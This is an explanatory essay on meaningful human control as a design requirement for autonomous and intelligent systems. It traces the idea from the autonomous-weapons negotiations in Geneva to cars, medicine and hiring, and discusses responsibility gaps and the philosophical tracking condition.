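# Meaningful human control as a design requirement for intelligent systems, beside usefulness, usability and acceptance

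## Where the requirement came from and what stands beside it

People have meaningful human control over an autonomous or intelligent system when their control is good enough to make them morally responsible for what the system does. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Philosophers and engineers have since turned it into a design requirement, which developers meet alongside the older requirements of usefulness, usability and acceptance.

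On 1 March 2019 Jeremy Banner was driving his Tesla Model 3 along a county road in Florida. He had switched on the autopilot ten seconds earlier when a truck with a semi-trailer turned out of a side road ahead of him, going much more slowly than he was. The car went under the trailer at full speed and Banner died. Makers of such cars hold that the driver is responsible at all times, so Banner was formally in charge. David Abbink, who studies human-robot interaction at Delft University of Technology, says in the university's *Ensuring that humans don’t become a machine's moral crumple zone* (2023) that in many crashes of this kind the human cannot realistically intervene in time. Developers automate what they can, and the user has to deal with whatever the system cannot handle. Banner had a brake pedal, but it is unclear whether he had a real chance to use it.

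### The weapons debate

Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty provision on reviewing new weapons, began circulating the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) quote the group's principle that "humans not computers and their algorithms should ultimately remain in control" of decisions about lethal force, and so bear moral responsibility for them.

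The principle of meaningful human control drew together several objections to weapons that pick their own targets. Some critics doubted that robots of the near future could tell combatants from civilians, or weigh civilian harm against military gain. Others held that letting a machine decide over life and death is wrong however good the machine is. Better sensors might resolve the doubt about telling combatants from civilians, but not this objection in principle. Critics also worried about a responsibility gap, in which there might be nobody to fairly blame after a war crime or a fatal accident. People who held any of these views could support human control, and many did. Denmark declared that all use of force must remain under human control, and more than 1,000 AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter against offensive weapons beyond such control. But Santoni de Sio and van den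 Hoven point out that neither policymakers nor designers had a detailed theory of meaningful human control, so they could not derive regulations or design guidelines from it.

An older requirement was that a human be "in the loop", meaning that a person takes part somewhere between the sensor and the shot. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American defence analysts, described how someone could meet this requirement without controlling anything. Their example is a person whose only task is to press a button by reflex when a light goes on. The weapon can't fire without this person, but they don't know why the light is on and have no option except to press the button, and a relay wired from the light to the trigger would produce the same shots.

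Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add less obvious failures. An operator may have real influence over one part of a process but none over the morally weightier part, as when someone can steer an aircraft but not affect what its software classifies as a target. An operator may also act deliberately and make a real difference, but misjudge what the machine can do or be in no psychological state to respond well. A government cannot fix this by naming a responsible officer. Some forms of civil liability require only simple causal control, but criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Blaming someone who lacked these is unfair and may also fail in court.

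Scholars disagreed about how much human control would be enough. One proposal relied on the careful planning in NATO's existing targeting procedures, which happens before anyone launches the weapon. Others insisted that a human operator decide close to the time of each attack. An operator who presses a button by reflex just before every attack would seem to meet this stricter rule, unless "decide" means more than pressing.

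Governments have discussed the same issues in Geneva for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties act by consensus. In 2023 they asked a group of governmental experts to formulate elements of a possible agreement, as Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) recounts. From 2024 the group's Dutch chair circulated a draft known as the rolling text. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), included the proviso that no part had consensus until the whole text did.

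Al-Monitor (2026) reported that by March 2026 the draft proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control" as a way of keeping these weapons within the laws of war. Pakistan's delegation had explained the pairing of judgement and control the previous September, according to *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean weekly 한겨레21. Judgement covers questions such as whether a target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. Control is the power to act on the answers by starting, stopping or redirecting an attack. Campaigners at Stop Killer Robots kept to the older phrase, telling the experts in their *Statement on Box V* (2026) that real accountability is possible only under meaningful human control, and that users' functional understanding of a weapon is a key component of that control.

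The experts adopted their report on 4 September 2026. It characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components operating together that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operating the system. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari considers this characterisation a mixed success. When changing sensors and processors feed a weapon through a network, it may not be possible to say in advance which combination is "the system". This is a problem for lawyers, and a bigger one for anyone who has to show that a person controls the system.

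Much of the June draft was gone by then. The Korean magazine 한겨레21 lists the deleted provisions: clauses on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, a limit on how many engagements a weapon may carry out on its own, and a ban on substantially changing its targets or mission without human approval. Delegates also fought over whether to write "human judgement and control" or "control and human judgement". Portugal and Pakistan, among others, feared that the second wording would permit control without a human, because "human" would no longer describe "control". Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, relays a Washington Post account that American and Russian diplomats rewrote the text during the last 15 hours and removed a requirement for human review before attacks on AI-selected targets. The account relies on anonymous sources, but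 한겨레21's reading of the two texts supports it on predictability and reliability.

*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the treaty's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Around 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (Farge, 2026, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*), and the agreement leaves open whether the accord would be legally binding. The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate a significant step forward in a release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), while Stop Killer Robots called it watered down. The Red Cross was still using the original phrase that week (ICRC, 2026, *Autonomous weapons*), but no treaty yet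 gives it a binding meaning.

### From weapons to cars, medicine and hiring

Designers of civilian systems took up the requirement without waiting for the talks in Geneva. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven were already discussing cars in 2018. Their examples included an armed drone that kills civilians by mistake and a driver who died in 2016 because his car's software mistook a large white truck for a piece of sky. At Delft, research on meaningful human control began with cars and aircraft, and Geert-Jan Houben, who leads the university's AI initiative, says that such control now also matters for medical diagnostics and staff recruitment. TU Delft's *Project 6* uses automated vehicles and AI-based hiring as case studies, and describes a handbook that covers recommender systems, care robots and warfare.

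The objection that machines must not decide over life and death hardly applies to a program that sorts job applications. The worry about responsibility does apply, and it became the central concern of meaningful human control in civilian uses. The obstacles to control vary considerably across these uses. A driver may understand what is going wrong but have no time to act, whereas a recruiter may have days to decide but not know why the program ranked an applicant low. Delft researchers have therefore explored recruitment tools that help staff understand the basis of a recommendation, so that they are equipped to reject it. Applicants are affected by the system but never use it.

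Abbink concedes that some people still find the idea too far from anything an engineer can use, and that others think settling responsibility by law is enough. But as already described, a statute can assign blame to a person without giving that person any means of control.

Value-sensitive design addresses the complaint about engineering. This approach, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take from Batya Friedman, Peter Kahn and van den Hoven's own earlier work, builds moral values into a technology while people are still designing it. This is partly because ethical aims can change a product during design, whereas afterwards they mostly feed political and academic discussion. The ethicist also has to state the value as requirements on systems, engineering and software that somebody can design for. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore present their own account as two design conditions.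 Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and facts, and tracing requires that its behaviour lead back to at least one person who understands it.

### Four requirements side by side

A requirement states what a system must do or be, in terms that someone can check. "The weapon shall remain under meaningful human control" can't be checked as it stands. Delegates in Geneva had the same difficulty with narrower terms. 한겨레21 reports that in September 2026 Russia, India and Israel objected that terms such as "traceability" were unclear, and a representative of the University of Nottingham responded with definitions. The proposed definition of traceability was recording, preserving and reconstructing the weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. An inspector could check whether the records allow such a reconstruction, though this is not yet tracing in the philosophers'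 sense, which requires that the behaviour be traced to a person. Turkey then remarked that absolute predictability is unrealistic for systems that learn, and Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for it to be absolute. Both were right, and the exchange shows why a usable requirement often has to specify a degree and the conditions under which it applies.

Engineers divide requirements into functional ones, which state what the system does, and non-functional ones, which state how well it must do it or within what limits. For example, a functional requirement might be that a car hands back the steering when the driver turns the wheel. A non-functional requirement might be that it does so within a set fraction of a second and leaves a tired driver enough time to react. Human control needs both kinds. In a case like Banner's, the car may well be able to hand back the steering, but it is an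 open question whether this leaves the driver enough time.

The neighbouring requirements are easiest to tell apart with an example, such as a program that ranks job applicants. Its usefulness is how well it meets the need it was built for, which is finding people who can do the job. Its usability is how effectively, efficiently and satisfactorily particular users can reach particular goals with it in a particular setting, such as recruiters in one office drawing up a sound shortlist. Acceptance is people's willingness to use the program or live with its use. Acceptability is whether they ought to accept it, given good reasons, regardless of what they actually do. A firm's recruiters might accept a program that turns away good candidates on grounds nobody could defend. A program could also be useful, usable and accepted while no one in the firm was in a position to answer for a rejection.

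Riekki and Mämmelä (2021) bring these demands together in *Research and Education Towards Smart and Sustainable World*. They imagine a world in which intelligent systems sense, decide and act largely by themselves, while people watch through interfaces and step in when needed. They argue that giving systems so much power to decide means considering both how people accept them and how people stay in control. In their account, people can broadly accept systems that are useful, usable and ethical. Useful systems fulfil human needs, usable ones are easy to use, and ethical ones follow a society's values, norms and laws, including those on safety, justice and privacy.

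"Can accept" is ambiguous here. It could be a prediction about behaviour or a judgement about what deserves acceptance. The first reading draws on research into technology acceptance, where the central factors are *perceived* usefulness and *perceived* ease of use. Riekki and Mämmelä add trust, which transparency can support. The second reading concerns acceptability, for which perceptions are not enough. Being ethical fits the second reading better, because people do accept systems that break their society's norms, sometimes without knowing it.

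In this scheme, human control and acceptance both set requirements for the system. The examples are enough cybersecurity to keep out intruders, consent management that lets people decide which operations to allow, and user interfaces for monitoring and control. Consent management and the interfaces are mainly functional requirements, while "enough" security is a matter of degree and needs a threshold before anyone can test it.

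Riekki and Mämmelä cite the principle of meaningful human control and its two conditions, but they argue for manual intervention mostly because things can go wrong. Parts fail without a backup, sensors contradict each other, a vehicle loses its connection, or the system works as designed but the design is flawed. These are good reasons to fit an override, but a developer interested only in usefulness would give them too, since a system that nobody can rescue from a fault will not serve its purpose for long. Responsibility requires more than a working override, because the person beside it may have no way of knowing when to use it.

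## Why require human control: the argument from responsibility

People want human control over machines for several reasons, but the case for making it a design requirement rests mainly on an argument about responsibility:

1. Someone should be responsible when a system causes serious harm.
2. A person is fairly responsible only for what they control.
3. Autonomous systems, especially those that learn, weaken the ordinary kinds of control.
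4. Design can restore a kind of control that suits such systems.
5. So designers should aim at that kind of control.

Premises 1 to 3 alone imply that a society must either do without such systems or accept harms for which nobody is answerable. This dilemma does not by itself give a reason to design for control. Premise 4 offers a way out of it, so the case for a design requirement depends heavily on that premise.

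### Learning machines and the responsibility gap

The dilemma goes back to Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which begins with how responsibility for machines is ordinarily divided. Operators who run a machine as its manual prescribes are responsible for the results, because they know from the manual what the machine will do. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, unless the candle exploded, in which case its manufacturer is.

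Matthias then imagined an office-tower lift that learns from the building's traffic. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at considerable cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. It may be possible to prove that waiting times will eventually approach the best achievable average, but a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors on the way, and the manufacturer cannot list them in a manual.

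Matthias argued that putting an expert beside every machine would not help. One of his examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, meant for places without an experienced pathologist. If a pathologist were there to check each image, nobody would need the program. He also thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, and concluded that traditional ideas of responsibility could not bridge the gap.

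People can lose control of a system for reasons other than its learning. *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2024) cites takeover times of two to 26 seconds for drivers of automated vehicles, which can be far too long in an emergency like Banner's. *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) adds that even designers may not fully understand their systems. Control is weaker still because many parties, often with different interests, develop and deploy a system.

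### Paying for harm and answering for it

Premise 1 looks too strong, since some harms are nobody's fault. Matthias himself described a NASA technician steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, when the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody would hold the technician responsible, and society spreads the cost through, for example, taxes and insurance. A government could treat harm from AI the same way, by setting up a no-fault fund for victims or imposing strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm its product causes whether or not the firm was careless. Victims would then get compensation without anyone having to show who controlled the system.

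Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, reply that deciding who pays does not settle who is responsible or how to prevent the next accident. Liability rules require evidence of harm and its cause, so they miss risky work that has not yet hurt anyone, and a rich company may simply pay. Blame also gives people a reason to take care and gives victims someone to resent. These are good reasons not to rely on insurance alone, but they are weaker against strict liability, since a firm that pays for every accident also has a reason to prevent accidents. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that some harms will have no culprit. Premise 1 is more plausible if it covers only serious harms that someone could have avoided by taking reasonable care, which excludes the vehicle on Mars.

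Strict liability also seems to contradict premise 2, because a firm may owe compensation for something it did not control. Separating kinds of responsibility, as van de Poel and Sand did in *Responsibility beyond control* (2023), helps here. Suppose someone slaps a friend in mid-conversation. The friend may fairly ask why, because people normally control their arms, but blame would be unfair if a seizure caused the slap. If the friend is hurt, the person who slapped them should arguably still call a doctor. So blame requires control, a demand for an explanation requires only a reasonable suspicion of control, and a duty to repair the harm may require only having caused it. Premise 2 holds for blame, which was Matthias's main concern, but not for every kind of responsibility.

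People can take on responsibility before they have control. Van de Poel and Sand mention Greta Thunberg and Nelson Mandela, who committed themselves to causes that were at first beyond their control. Similarly, an engineer might accept responsibility for what a car will do to pedestrians, and then build the controls needed to fulfil it. But van de Poel and Sand think taking on such responsibility is often admirable rather than obligatory, so society can't count on it.

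### Four gaps

If there are several kinds of responsibility, several things can go missing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four gaps.

A *culpability gap* arises when people contribute to an avoidable wrong but each has a legitimate excuse. An automated car may involve a driver, a manufacturer, and separate suppliers of software and machine learning. It may also use data from other drivers, while public agencies set standards, regulate traffic and license drivers. They can all contribute to a crash that none of them could have foreseen.

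A *moral accountability gap* arises when one person can't explain their actions to another, as when a doctor can't tell a patient why she reached a diagnosis because she relied on an opaque program. When officials can't give the public an explanation they owe, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call it a *public accountability gap*. Opaque software is one cause. Another is that agencies that automate their decisions shift discretion from case workers, whom citizens could meet, to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private contractors. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which describes contractors who could not or would not explain the failures of welfare systems in some American states.

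The *active responsibility gap* exists before any harm occurs. People who build or use a system may not recognise their duties to others. A manager, for example, may believe that her product benefits the public and that its effects on privacy are not her concern. People may also know their duties but be unable to fulfil them. Soldiers may know the laws of war and still use a new weapon illegally because they had too little training or could not resist pressure from superiors.

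One remedy is unlikely to close all four responsibility gaps. Explainable AI, meaning techniques that let people see how a system gets from inputs to outputs, could help the doctor. But an explanation that only a few experts can give, months after a crash, does not help drivers foresee one. Blame does not always require an explanation either. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a commander who knowingly deploys an unpredictable weapon can be culpable when it unlawfully kills civilians, even if nobody can say why it hit them, because the commander should have known better than to use it.

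### Doubts about the gap

If the commander is to blame after all, there may never have been a responsibility gap. Some critics doubt that the problem is new, and others doubt that it exists.

Bureaucracies and companies caused harms with no clear culprit long before machine learning. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. *Responsibility gaps and technology* attributes the problem to how people think about responsibility rather than to any advanced technology. The philosophers Simpson and Müller, whose position Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, compare AI to bridges. Society accepts that bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone involved took reasonable precautions. They argue that it can accept the same of AI, provided that the technology reduces risk overall and for each person, and that its makers keep failures as rare as is technically feasible.

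Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that the problem is partly old, but think the comparison with bridges assumes what is in dispute. Engineers and courts know roughly what reasonable care means for a bridge, whereas lawyers are still arguing about what it means for a system whose behaviour depends on manufacturers, programmers and users. Letting engineers set the threshold for reasonable care would also be risky. Courts have moved away from letting the medical profession alone define negligence, partly because its opinion may reflect its own interests. This reply shows only that standards of care for AI are unsettled for now, and the comparison with bridges will become more convincing as they settle.

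Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, go further and deny that there are any responsibility gaps. A gap in their sense requires that blame be fitting for what an artificial agent did but that no human be to blame. They argue that this does not happen, because either the harm was a mere accident, for which blame is not fitting, or somebody was indirectly at fault through an earlier choice. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, had already named designers, engineers, software developers, manufacturers and regulators as candidates.

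This is a serious objection to the gap, but it does not refute premise 3. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks accept that control can fall short and consider this the real problem. An autonomous car has causal control over its brakes, but it cannot respond to moral considerations as a competent driver can. They call such a shortfall a *control gap* and hold that people have a duty to close it because it exposes others to unacceptable risks. Meaningful human control is one of the four means they propose, along with safety engineering, social control and making the machine itself a moral agent.

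Someone who accepts their view can keep most of the argument, but must base it on risk instead of blame. Human control then becomes one option among several, and a developer might be able to do without it by making the system safe enough in other ways. Some practical difficulties also remain, since somebody may be at fault for a crash even though the victim cannot find out which supplier made the mistake. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) therefore proposes replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with two narrower ones, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments.

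### Can anyone design for it?

Premise 4 can still hold if nobody can predict what a learning system will do, because people can be responsible for results they could not predict. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. They can't foresee the outcome, but they know they are relying on chance, and they can't blame the coin. The control that responsibility requires therefore need not be moment-by-moment steering.

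Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that a self-driving car could be under meaningful human control without a supervisor if it kept to a dedicated lane with signs it could read and fairly predictable traffic. They doubt this for present-day battlefields, and for systems that can reprogram themselves in ways that no longer demonstrably respond to human reasons. So premise 4 is true of some systems in some settings. In other cases, a designer may have to restrict the settings in which the system is used or advise against using it at all.

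Another worry is that "meaningful human control" is too vague to design for. Horowitz and Scharre were among those who raised it early in the weapons debate. The phrase doesn't specify which humans should have control (operators, designers, regulators or the people the system affects) or what they should control (the training data, the inputs, the outputs or the decision to use the system at all). One team could give an operator a veto, another could select the training data carefully, and both could claim to have met the requirement.

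Supporters of the concept concede much of this. In their introduction to a research handbook on meaningful human control, Abbink and colleagues call the term's precise meaning an open question. They also repeat a suggestion from the weapons debate that it is an approach rather than a solution. Diplomats found the loose wording useful because it let them discuss weapons without first defining autonomy, but engineers don't get that benefit.

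The conditions of tracking and tracing make the idea more definite, but they need work too. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, points out that "reasons" can mean the considerations that move someone to act or those that really count in favour of acting. A woman who takes an umbrella to work because she wrongly expects rain has only the first kind of reason. Veluwenkamp argues that systems should track the second kind, and a designer who picks the first may build a system that carries out its users' mistakes.

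Still, an ambiguity that someone can find and fix is no reason to abandon a concept. "Safe" is not very precise either, so engineers state which hazards they mean and how much risk they will tolerate. The vagueness objection succeeds when a specification requires "meaningful human control" without explaining it, but it has much less force when the team states who is to control what, and why.

### Other purposes of control

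The reason for requiring human control matters because control can serve purposes other than responsibility. Davidovic (2025) observes in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare* that most policy proposals on AI-enabled weapons rely heavily on human control or judgement, although people can exercise such control in various ways. She argues that policymakers need a careful taxonomy of these ways before they can act on the proposals.

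One way to sort them is by purpose. People may want human control because it prevents mistakes, because they owe it to the dignity of those on the receiving end, or because citizens should have a say in decisions about them. Dignity is what TU Delft's *What is meaningful human control?* appeals to in the case of a job seeker whom an algorithm has mischaracterised, and who wants someone to give the application proper consideration. For a firm that uses a program to rank applicants, each purpose calls for something different:

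| Purpose of control | What the firm has to build |
|---|---|
| Responsibility | A role for someone who knows the program's limits and has the time and authority to overrule it, with a record of who decided |
| Safety, here meaning fewer wrong decisions | A human check at those points where trials show that it reduces mistakes, and nowhere else |
| Dignity | A step at which a person reads and considers each application before the firm rejects it |
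| Democratic legitimacy | Reasons that applicants can understand, a way to contest the result and a say in the criteria |

These designs can conflict. Suppose trials show that recruiters overrule good recommendations more often than bad ones. A firm that cared only about accuracy should then take away the recruiters' veto. A firm that cared about responsibility would have to keep the veto and train the recruiters better, or make sure that whoever chose the program understands it well enough to answer for its rejections. Dignity would require someone to read every application, even if that person agreed with the program each time.

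Abbink and colleagues warn against overrating human control, since a more independent system may be safer. A self-driving car can't be drunk. Where safety is the only purpose, certifying the system might replace human control. An institution may also want a human in the process mainly to reassure the public, and the appearance of control can be enough for that. A designer who mistakes that appearance for responsibility will end up giving the human a role like that of a weapon operator who presses a button whenever a light goes on.

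### Control and bad ends

People can also have full control of a system and use it for something wrong. Suppose a firm's managers commission a program to filter out job applicants over 50. The program does what they want, they understand how it works, and they can stop it at any time. There is no responsibility gap, because the managers are plainly to blame. The applicants know whom to sue, but they are still rejected because of their age.

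Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore describe meaningful human control as necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally or societally good. They require that a system respond to human reasons, and people can have bad aims. But they also say that these must be the relevant moral reasons, and that deciding which reasons are relevant is itself a moral judgement. If the applicants' claim to fair treatment is among the relevant reasons, the managers' program fails the tracking condition and so was never under meaningful human control. On Veluwenkamp's reading, it is even harder to see how a system under such control could serve a bad end, because it would have to respond to the reasons that really count.

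It is safer for a specification to keep the two matters separate. One requirement can state who must be able to direct the program and answer for it, and another can forbid the program from selecting by age. An inspector could then find that the managers' program meets the first requirement but violates the second.

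## Tracking: the system responds to human reasons

The tracking condition requires a system's behaviour to change with the relevant human reasons and facts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven built it from two older philosophical theories, one of responsibility and one of knowledge.

### Guidance control

In 1998 the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published a theory of *guidance control*, the control people need over an action to be responsible for it. A person has guidance control if the process that produces the action would respond to strong reasons for doing something else and is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted the responsiveness condition into tracking and the ownership condition into tracing.

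Suppose a woman with severe agoraphobia sees from her window that a stranger in the street needs help. She accepts that she ought to go out, and it would be safe, but her fear keeps her indoors and would do so even if the reason to go out were much stronger, so blaming her would be unfair. Her neighbour also sees the stranger but stays in because he is watching television. He would have run out for his own child, so the process behind his inaction does respond to reasons, and he is to blame for ignoring this one. It doesn't matter that he can't make his child appear in the street, because the imagined case only shows what kind of process is at work in him.

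Fischer and Ravizza require only moderate responsiveness to reasons. As Veluwenkamp explains their view, the process must be sensitive to the relevant reasons in many circumstances but need only lead the person to act on them in some. A much stricter standard would excuse every wrongdoer, since anyone who does wrong has failed to act on a reason.

Fischer and Ravizza's theory of guidance control was mainly about processes inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven let the process include machines, so that an operator, an interface and a weapon can together form the mechanism through which someone acts. The theory can be extended this way because it doesn't base responsibility on a special human power to escape ordinary causes. If it did, handing any decision to a machine would destroy responsibility. Under guidance control, people can delegate a decision and still control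 the result, provided that the whole process responds to reasons.

### Adding "if it were otherwise"

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make "responds to reasons" more precise using Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which they explain with a tennis match. A viewer sees Federer about to beat Nadal in the Wimbledon final and goes to make coffee. When she returns, Federer is serving for the match, so she switches off the television and concludes that he is champion. But rain had stopped play while she was away, and the BBC was showing the previous year's final between the same two players. The real match later resumes and Federer wins it. The viewer's belief is true and well grounded, but she doesn't know that Federer won, because she would have believed it even if he had lost.

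For a person S to know a proposition P, Nozick therefore required that:

1. P is true.
2. S believes P.
3. If P were false, S would not believe P.
4. If P were true, S would believe P.

The viewer fails the third condition. The fourth adds a requirement even when P is true, because it also covers somewhat different situations in which P would still hold.

The same conditionals apply to an instrument. Suppose an officer uses software to check whether there are children at a target. If there were none, the software should not report any, and if there were some, it should report them. Software that works with probabilities can also meet this standard, but somebody has to decide how reliable it must be.

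So far the software tracks only facts. Human control also requires the system to track what those facts give people reason to do. If the people at the target turned out to be young men carrying explosives, the officer might have a reason to attack that she lacked before, and the system would have to let her plan change. The system fails this condition if the reasons it tracks don't reflect the facts, or if its behaviour doesn't follow those reasons. *Meaningful human control* (2021) compares a system that meets the condition to a thermometer, whose mercury rises and falls with the temperature of the room.

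*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) applies the tracking condition to teams of people and drone swarms. It separates two tasks the condition requires: deciding which moral reasons are relevant, and including sensors to detect the relevant facts.

### Right answers from the wrong property

A system can give correct answers without tracking what its users care about. In an example Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take from Ribeiro and colleagues, a program trained to tell photos of wolves from photos of huskies sorts new photos without a mistake. But it has only learned to look for snow, because most of the wolves in its training photos stood in snow and the huskies did not.

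To track wolves, the program would have to meet three conditions:

1. When it is looking at a wolf, it answers "wolf".
2. If it were looking at some other animal, in snow or among green plants, it would not answer "wolf".
3. If it were looking at a wolf, in snow or among green plants, it would answer "wolf".

| Photo | Program's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf in snow | Wolf | Right |
| Husky on grass | Husky | Right |
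| Husky in snow | Wolf | Wrong, so it fails condition 2 |
| Wolf on grass | Husky | Wrong, so it fails condition 3 |

The program's score depends on how often the last two kinds of photo appear in the test. Suppose 95 of 100 test photos follow the usual pattern. The program then gets 95% right, but it would get only 50% right if each animal appeared equally often on both backgrounds. More test photos from the same source would not reveal the problem, so tests for tracking need to include cases that break the pattern.

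Suppose a sheep farmer connects the program to a device that drives off wolves. She wants to protect her flock without hurting dogs. On the first snowy day, the device goes off at a neighbour's husky. The farmer may be able to adjust or stop the device whenever she likes, but it can't respond to her reason for having it because it can't distinguish wolves from dogs.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want the conditionals to hold in "a great variety of possible worlds". No program could cope with all of them. It should handle snow, but perhaps not a husky that someone has dyed to look like a wolf. The conditionals don't specify which variations a program must handle, so a design team has to decide which ones matter for the intended use.

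### Whose reasons count

The original definition requires only that the reasons be human. A system could therefore override its operator and still be under meaningful human control, if it responded to the relevant reasons of designers, legislators or others. That makes it important to know what to do when these people disagree.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, offer a way of laying out the candidates. Their *proximity scale* orders reasons by how closely they influence what the system does. Several of their examples fit into one journey, in which a driver called John is on his way home at night with the autopilot on. The car steers right. Many reasons could explain this, and they lie at different distances from the turn:

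| Position on the scale | Reason | Who typically holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Most proximal | To steer right now | The driver |
| Further away | To leave the motorway at this exit | The driver |
| Further still | To get home safely | The driver |
| Most distal | To obey traffic law and help crash victims | Legislators and society |

Distal reasons usually reach further in time and are more complex, and they affect the car through simpler, more proximal ones. Only the order of the reasons matters, so even if a vehicle on Mars responds to its driver after a long delay, the intention to avoid a crater is more proximal than the plan for the mission.

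The scale extends John Michon's 1985 model from traffic psychology, which divides driving into strategic planning, tactical manoeuvring and operational control. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio worry that, under this model, people could count as in control when they hold only "very loose reins", because the car follows their general plan through processes they don't understand. The model also leaves out people outside the car.

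Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use the scale to analyse the 2016 crash of the Tesla that mistook a truck for sky. The car responded well to the driver's proximal reasons, since it would have slowed down if he had braked. It did not respond to his more distal plan to arrive safely. It missed the truck and also failed to detect that the driver was not ready to step in, so it did not gradually slow down and stop in the emergency lane. They conclude that better automation can sometimes *increase* meaningful human control. This is plausible for tracking, though a more capable car may be harder for its driver to understand.

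The scale doesn't settle conflicts between reasons, so Mecacci and Santoni de Sio add two sample rules. The car responds to a proximal reason only if it doesn't conflict with a more distal one. Among the reasons that remain, it responds to the most proximal. In their example, John comes across a wrecked car. He knows he should help but doesn't feel like it, so he grabs the wheel and accelerates. His car disconnects the wheel and pedals, pulls over, calls the emergency services and tells him to put on his safety vest and help. It does this because both his wish to accelerate and his plan to go home conflict with a more distal reason, the legal duty to rescue.

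These rules favour law and safety over the driver's freedom. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that other rules could do the reverse, and they leave the choice to moral and political debate. But a reason's distance is a poor guide to its importance. Suppose a child runs into the road and John swerves across a solid line. The ban on crossing the line is more distal than his intention to swerve, so the first rule would block the manoeuvre. A designer could reply that the law's aim of protecting life is more distal still. The result then depends on how the designer ranks two legal norms, a moral choice that can't be derived from the scale.

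Pedestrians' reasons are also hard to place on a scale that orders reasons by their influence on the car. A pedestrian's reason to cross the road may be as immediate as John's reason to accelerate, but she can't control the car directly. Her reasons affect it only through its sensors, its makers' choices and the law. The makers may have reasons of their own, such as avoiding unnecessary stops that annoy customers. The scale doesn't show whose reasons ought to have more influence.

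Some reasons may never reach the system. *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI* (Pozzi and Santoni de Sio, 2026) discusses a system that supports clinicians in managing pain. Patients and clinicians may have relevant knowledge that the system and the practices around it don't let them contribute. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio regard this as an epistemic injustice, a wrong done to someone as a knower, and argue that it undermines tracking. Inviting patients to participate won't fix this if their contributions change nothing.

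*Privilege Under Review* (2026) disputes part of this reasoning. It calls for better evidence that such injustices occur in health AI, and rejects the assumption that they are always in tension with meaningful human control. For tracking, however, whether a patient has been treated unjustly matters less than whether the patient's reasons can reach the system. If they can't, they can't change what the system does.

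### Reasons that move people and reasons that are good

Once a team has chosen whose reasons the system should track, it still has to decide between the reasons that move those people (*motivating* reasons) and the reasons that actually count in favour of acting (*normative* reasons). Veluwenkamp finds that writers on tracking often fail to distinguish the two. For instance, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio include intentions, plans and norms on their scale of reasons, though none of these is strictly a reason.

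Veluwenkamp bases the argument for normative reasons on guidance control. A drug addict acts on an irresistible desire and a belief that the drug will satisfy it, so her behaviour follows her motivating reasons closely. But she can't respond to the good reasons she has to stop. If responding to motivating reasons were enough for guidance control, she would have it, and the theory would fail in one of the cases it was meant to explain. Tracking is appealing because of its connection to guidance control, so it should use normative reasons too. Veluwenkamp therefore keeps the proximity scale but uses normative reasons at every distance.

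The repair creates a new problem, because some normative reasons are *agent-neutral*, meaning that they are reasons for everyone. If I should visit my mother because she is my mother, the reason is specific to me. If I should visit her because it would produce happiness, then anyone who could produce as much happiness has an equally strong reason to do so. Classical utilitarians think that all moral reasons are of this neutral kind. Veluwenkamp argues as follows:

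1. Meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. Tracking plays an important part in this, because the people whose reasons the system tracks are the ones in control.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, the operator's reasons are also the designer's, so tracking cannot single anyone out.
4. So this account of control is incompatible with the view that all reasons are agent-neutral.

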